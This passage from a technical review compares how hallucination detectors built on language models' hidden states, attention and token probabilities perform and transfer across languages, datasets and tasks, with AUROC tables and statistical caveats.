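The full set beats the best single source in 12 of the 18 cells, ties in one and loses in five, with an average lead of a little over one point. It has the highest AUROC of all seven configurations in five cells. A pair comes first in ten and a single source in three. InternalInspector's full set, by contrast, came first on all six of its datasets.

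The best single source also changes from row to row. Hidden states are best in eight cells, attention in seven and probabilities in three. Only Qwen2.5 and Aya have the same best source on all three datasets.

### The HalluScore results

The largest loss in the table, for Phi-4-mini on HalluScore, is weak evidence against combining. All seven configurations have the same F1 score there, 97.8%, but their AUROCs range from 0.382 for attention to 0.670 for hidden states with probabilities. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers that the estimator flags, so an estimator that flags every answer gets a high F1 if nearly all the answers are wrong.

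Phi-4-mini's F1 score implies that it got only nine of the 206 test answers right, since flagging all of them as wrong gives the paper's figure of 97.77% if 197 are wrong. With nine right answers, random guessing would produce AUROCs between about 0.31 and 0.69 in 95% of samples, and every Phi-4-mini AUROC on this dataset falls in that range. The same calculation gives 12 right answers for Aya, 16 for SILMA and 17 for Ministral, so Aya's gain of 8.2 points deserves similar caution. Without the Phi-4-mini result on this dataset, the full set's average lead over the best single source rises to 2.0 points.

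### A source that reverses

Alansari and colleagues also trained each estimator in one language and tested it in the other. The full set worked reasonably well for most models, but it did worse than guessing for SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic. The table shows SILMA's AUROCs on TruthfulQA.

| Sources | English only | Arabic only | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.679 | 0.758 | 0.324 | 0.426 |
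| Attention | 0.700 | 0.769 | 0.707 | 0.638 |
| Probabilities | 0.635 | 0.717 | 0.652 | 0.641 |
| Hidden states + attention | 0.677 | 0.772 | 0.389 | 0.430 |
| Hidden states + probabilities | 0.685 | 0.784 | 0.376 | 0.402 |
| Attention + probabilities | 0.707 | 0.793 | 0.753 | 0.670 |
| All three | 0.700 | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.439 |

Hidden states are informative within each language. But after training on English, the estimator ranks wrong Arabic answers above right ones about two thirds of the time (AUROC 0.324). This is well below the 0.5 expected from chance, so patterns that went with right answers in English go with wrong ones in Arabic. Every combination that includes hidden states scores below 0.5 on Arabic, while attention combined with probabilities reaches 0.753, higher than the same pair scores within English.

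A difference in scale between the languages is an unlikely cause, because the researchers map every feature to the same bell-shaped distribution, separately for each language, before each cross-language test. This removes shifts in scale but keeps the order of the values, so it can't correct a feature whose relation to correctness is reversed in the other language. The dataset also seems an unlikely cause, because SILMA's hidden states transfer well from HalluScore to Arabic TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.663. Alansari and colleagues suggest that models optimised for Arabic represent the two languages less similarly than multilingual models do. The results for SILMA and ALLaM fit this explanation, but two models are little evidence for a general rule.

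The two-score model used earlier shows how one source can ruin a combination. Suppose two uncorrelated scores have AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75 in training, which correspond to separations of 0.74 and 0.95. The best weights are proportional to those separations, and the weighted sum reaches an AUROC of 0.80. Now keep the weights and change only the second source:

| Second source on the new data | AUROC of the combination |
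|---|---|
| Works as in training | 0.80 |
| Carries no signal | 0.63 |
| Reverses, with equal strength | 0.42 |

The first source alone would still score 0.70 in all three cases. The combination's score drops most when the source that reverses was the stronger one in training, because the estimator then gives it the larger weight. The training data gives no sign of the reversal, and more data from the same language wouldn't help.

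Singh and colleagues also saw the reversal in feed-forward outputs when the documents got longer, so it isn't limited to hidden states or to changes of language.

### Average gains and the tests over seeds

CrossHallu tests six models on a change of language, a change of dataset within Arabic, and both changes together, each in both directions, which gives 36 transfer cases. The full set of sources beats the best single source in 23 of them. Alansari and colleagues report the full set's average lead over each smaller configuration, in points.

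| Full set compared with | No change | New language | New dataset | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | +3.2 | +4.9 | +4.1 | +5.9 |
| Attention | +9.5 | −0.6 | +10.2 | +3.8 |
| Probabilities | +9.5 | +2.7 | +8.2 | +7.7 |
| Hidden states + attention | +3.4 | +1.2 | +3.6 | +2.1 |
| Hidden states + probabilities | +0.7 | +2.4 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Attention + probabilities | +3.7 | −3.2 | +2.7 | +2.4 |

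The full set's leads over single sources are mostly larger than its leads over pairs, so adding a second source usually helps more than adding a third. The exceptions are in the language column, where attention alone does slightly better than the full set. This is entirely due to one model, SILMA. Without it, the full set leads attention by 4.0 points across languages and the combination of attention and probabilities by 1.7. The apparent advantage of attention over hidden states across languages also shrinks, from 5.5 points to 0.6. These averages therefore show that hidden states failed badly for one of the six models, but not that attention generally transfers better between languages.

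The researchers ran a paired t-test over the six seeds for every comparison. Of 324 tests, 190 had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about 16, so retraining noise can't explain most of the differences. But the 190 include losses as well as gains. Across languages, the full set differs significantly from attention with probabilities in 7 of 12 cases, and it is worse on average.

The tests also don't measure how the results would change with new questions. On Arabic TruthfulQA, Phi-4-mini's F1 scores imply 45 right and 148 wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.75 on that many answers has a standard error of about 4 points, so the choice of questions could affect many of the small leads over pairs. More seeds also can't show whether SILMA is a rare exception. That would take tests on more language models.

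### Transfer between kinds of task

Beigi and colleagues tested whether InternalInspector, using all three of its sources, works on datasets it wasn't trained on. In one test, they trained it on a dataset of the same kind as the test dataset, such as CommonsenseQA when testing on BoolQ. In the other, they trained it on four datasets of the other two kinds. SciQA, a set of science questions, replaces TriviaQA here.

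| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the same kind of task | Trained on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQA | 0.836 | 0.737 | 0.619 |
| MMLU | 0.815 | 0.707 | 0.598 |
| BoolQ | 0.812 | 0.694 | 0.592 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.585 |
| SQuAD | 0.807 | 0.683 | 0.594 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.791 | 0.698 | 0.539 |

Moving to another dataset of the same kind lowers accuracy by 10.5 points on average, more than the 9.3 points that the full set of sources gained over the best single source in the ablation. Moving to a different kind of task lowers accuracy by 21.6 points. A misplaced threshold may cause part of either loss.

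The table doesn't show which source transfers, because Beigi and colleagues tested only the full combination of three sources on new datasets. An estimator trained on factual questions may learn to rely on feed-forward states, which are InternalInspector's weakest source on reading tasks. If so, a single source might have transferred better than all three, but finding out would require an ablation on the new datasets. Yang and colleagues leave the same question open. TriLens averages an AUROC of 0.848 on datasets it wasn't trained on, but that figure is for all three entropies together.

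### Attention against hidden states

An older study, *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), does compare how well two sources transfer between tasks. It trained two detectors to find statements in Llama-2-7B-chat's output that a supplied text doesn't support. The first is a logistic regression on 1,024 ratios, one per attention head. Each ratio is the head's average attention weight on the supplied text, divided by the sum of that weight and its average weight on the newly written tokens. The second is a classifier on the hidden states of a single layer. The study trained each detector on question answering and tested it on summarization, and vice versa.

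The hidden states in the table come from the 28th layer. "Marked spans" are stretches of text that GPT-4o had already separated into supported and unsupported. "Windows" are eight-token chunks, which are closer to real use, where nobody has marked the boundaries.

| Training task and new task | Text unit | Hidden states, same task | Attention, same task | Hidden states, new task | Attention, new task |
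|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to summaries | Marked spans | 0.914 | 0.912 | 0.836 | 0.853 |
| Summaries to questions | Marked spans | 0.833 | 0.888 | 0.847 | 0.820 |
| Questions to summaries | Windows | 0.973 | 0.871 | 0.577 | 0.661 |
| Summaries to questions | Windows | 0.952 | 0.853 | 0.588 | 0.660 |

On windows, hidden states score about 10 points better than the other source on the training task but 7 to 8 points worse on the new one, so choosing by training-task scores would have selected the worse source for the new task. On marked spans, the transfer results are mixed.

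The hidden-state scores on windows are oddly high, though. Windows should be harder to classify than marked spans, and attention does worse on them, but hidden states do better. Windows from the same answer are similar, so if some were used for training and others for testing, the classifier could have recognised the answer instead of detecting the error. This would not raise scores on a new task.

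Chuang and colleagues didn't combine the two sources in this comparison, but Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) did in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*. Their estimator is a small transformer that looks for unsupported claims in text written by Mistral 7B. They measured PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, on validation biographies, after tuning the settings separately for each set of inputs. Hidden states alone scored 0.582. Attention weights with token probabilities scored 0.642, and adding hidden states to that pair lowered the score to 0.589. The versions with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while those with attention could go ten passes without overfitting.

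The third source clearly did harm here, but the estimator was still being tested on biographies, the topic it was trained on. On seven other topics, such as films and landmarks, Shelmanov and colleagues compared whole methods. Their estimator averaged 0.44, against 0.35 for SAPLMA, which uses hidden states, and 0.34 for Lookback Lens, which uses attention. SAPLMA beat Lookback Lens on four of the seven topics, so attention had no general advantage there. With Gemma 2, Lookback Lens did better than SAPLMA in Russian (0.58 against 0.51) and Chinese (0.48 against 0.33) and equalled it in German. The methods also use different classifiers, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the source alone.

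Later tests make it even harder to name one source that always transfers. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tests several attention-based detectors on the six parts of HaluBench. Lookback Lens's AUROC fell by 0.15, to 0.51, on parts it hadn't been trained on, while RAUQ and INTRYGUE lost at most 0.01. These two don't use the training data to select attention heads or a layer. All the detectors use attention, so the difference seems to come from how closely each one fits its training set.

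Results from hidden states vary as much. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), estimators trained on RAGTruth scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on HaluEval's question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries, even though RAGTruth also contains summaries. HaluEval's wording may partly explain the high scores.

The evidence conflicts on whether feed-forward neurons, a source CrossHallu doesn't include, transfer across datasets and domains. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports positive transfer in all six directions between three question-answering datasets, but only on Gemma 3 4B. The first study's domains include code and science, so they probably differ more from each other than the second study's datasets do.

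Moving an estimator to another language model is a different problem, because the same position in a vector can mean different things in different models. In a pilot study in *CHORD* (2026), SAPLMA and two other trained detectors did little better than guessing when moved between three models of about 8 billion parameters, even though the vectors had the same length. Chuang and colleagues had some success with attention ratios, using linear regression to map the 1,600 heads of Llama-2-13B-chat to the 1,024 of the 7B model. The 7B detector then scored 0.806 on the larger model's answers to questions, compared with 0.933 for a detector trained on the larger model. A developer who has labelled answers from the new model is therefore better off retraining the estimator.

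### Combining sources as insurance

Alansari and colleagues call the combined set the most reliable choice. Their results support this if the developer doesn't know which source will work best, as is usual before moving to new data. A developer with labelled answers only for the original language and dataset might pick the source that scored highest there, but that source remained the best of the three in only 21 of CrossHallu's 36 transfer cases. The next table compares this strategy with others.

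| Strategy | Average AUROC over 36 transfer cases | Cases below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single source, chosen in hindsight | 0.643 | 1 |
| All three sources | 0.637 | 3 |
| Attention + probabilities | 0.631 | 2 |
| Single source that was best before the move | 0.617 | 4 |
| Attention alone | 0.592 | 6 |
| Hidden states alone | 0.587 | 8 |
| Probabilities alone | 0.575 | 3 |

On average, the full set scores 0.6 points lower than a perfect choice of source and 2.0 points higher than a realistic one, which it beats in 26 of the 36 cases. The gain is largest for Ministral. Probabilities were its best source on English TruthfulQA but scored only 0.524 on HalluScore, where the full set scored 0.671.

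But combining the sources doesn't limit the worst loss here. When SILMA moves from English to Arabic, attention, the realistic choice, scores 0.707, while the full set scores 0.433. That loss of 27 points is almost twice the largest gain. Each added source protects against failure of the others, but it can also reverse, and a jointly trained estimator can't drop it afterwards.

A few labels from the new setting reduce this risk considerably. With 100 labelled answers, half of them right, a source with a true AUROC of 0.324 would score significantly below chance nearly nine times in ten. The developer can then leave it out and retrain on the remaining sources. This is easier with a separate detector for each source, because the developer can check each one on its own and remove a bad one without retraining the others. A developer who has no labels from the new setting but knows that a source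 is unstable between languages or datasets is better off leaving it out, even if it improves the score on the original data.
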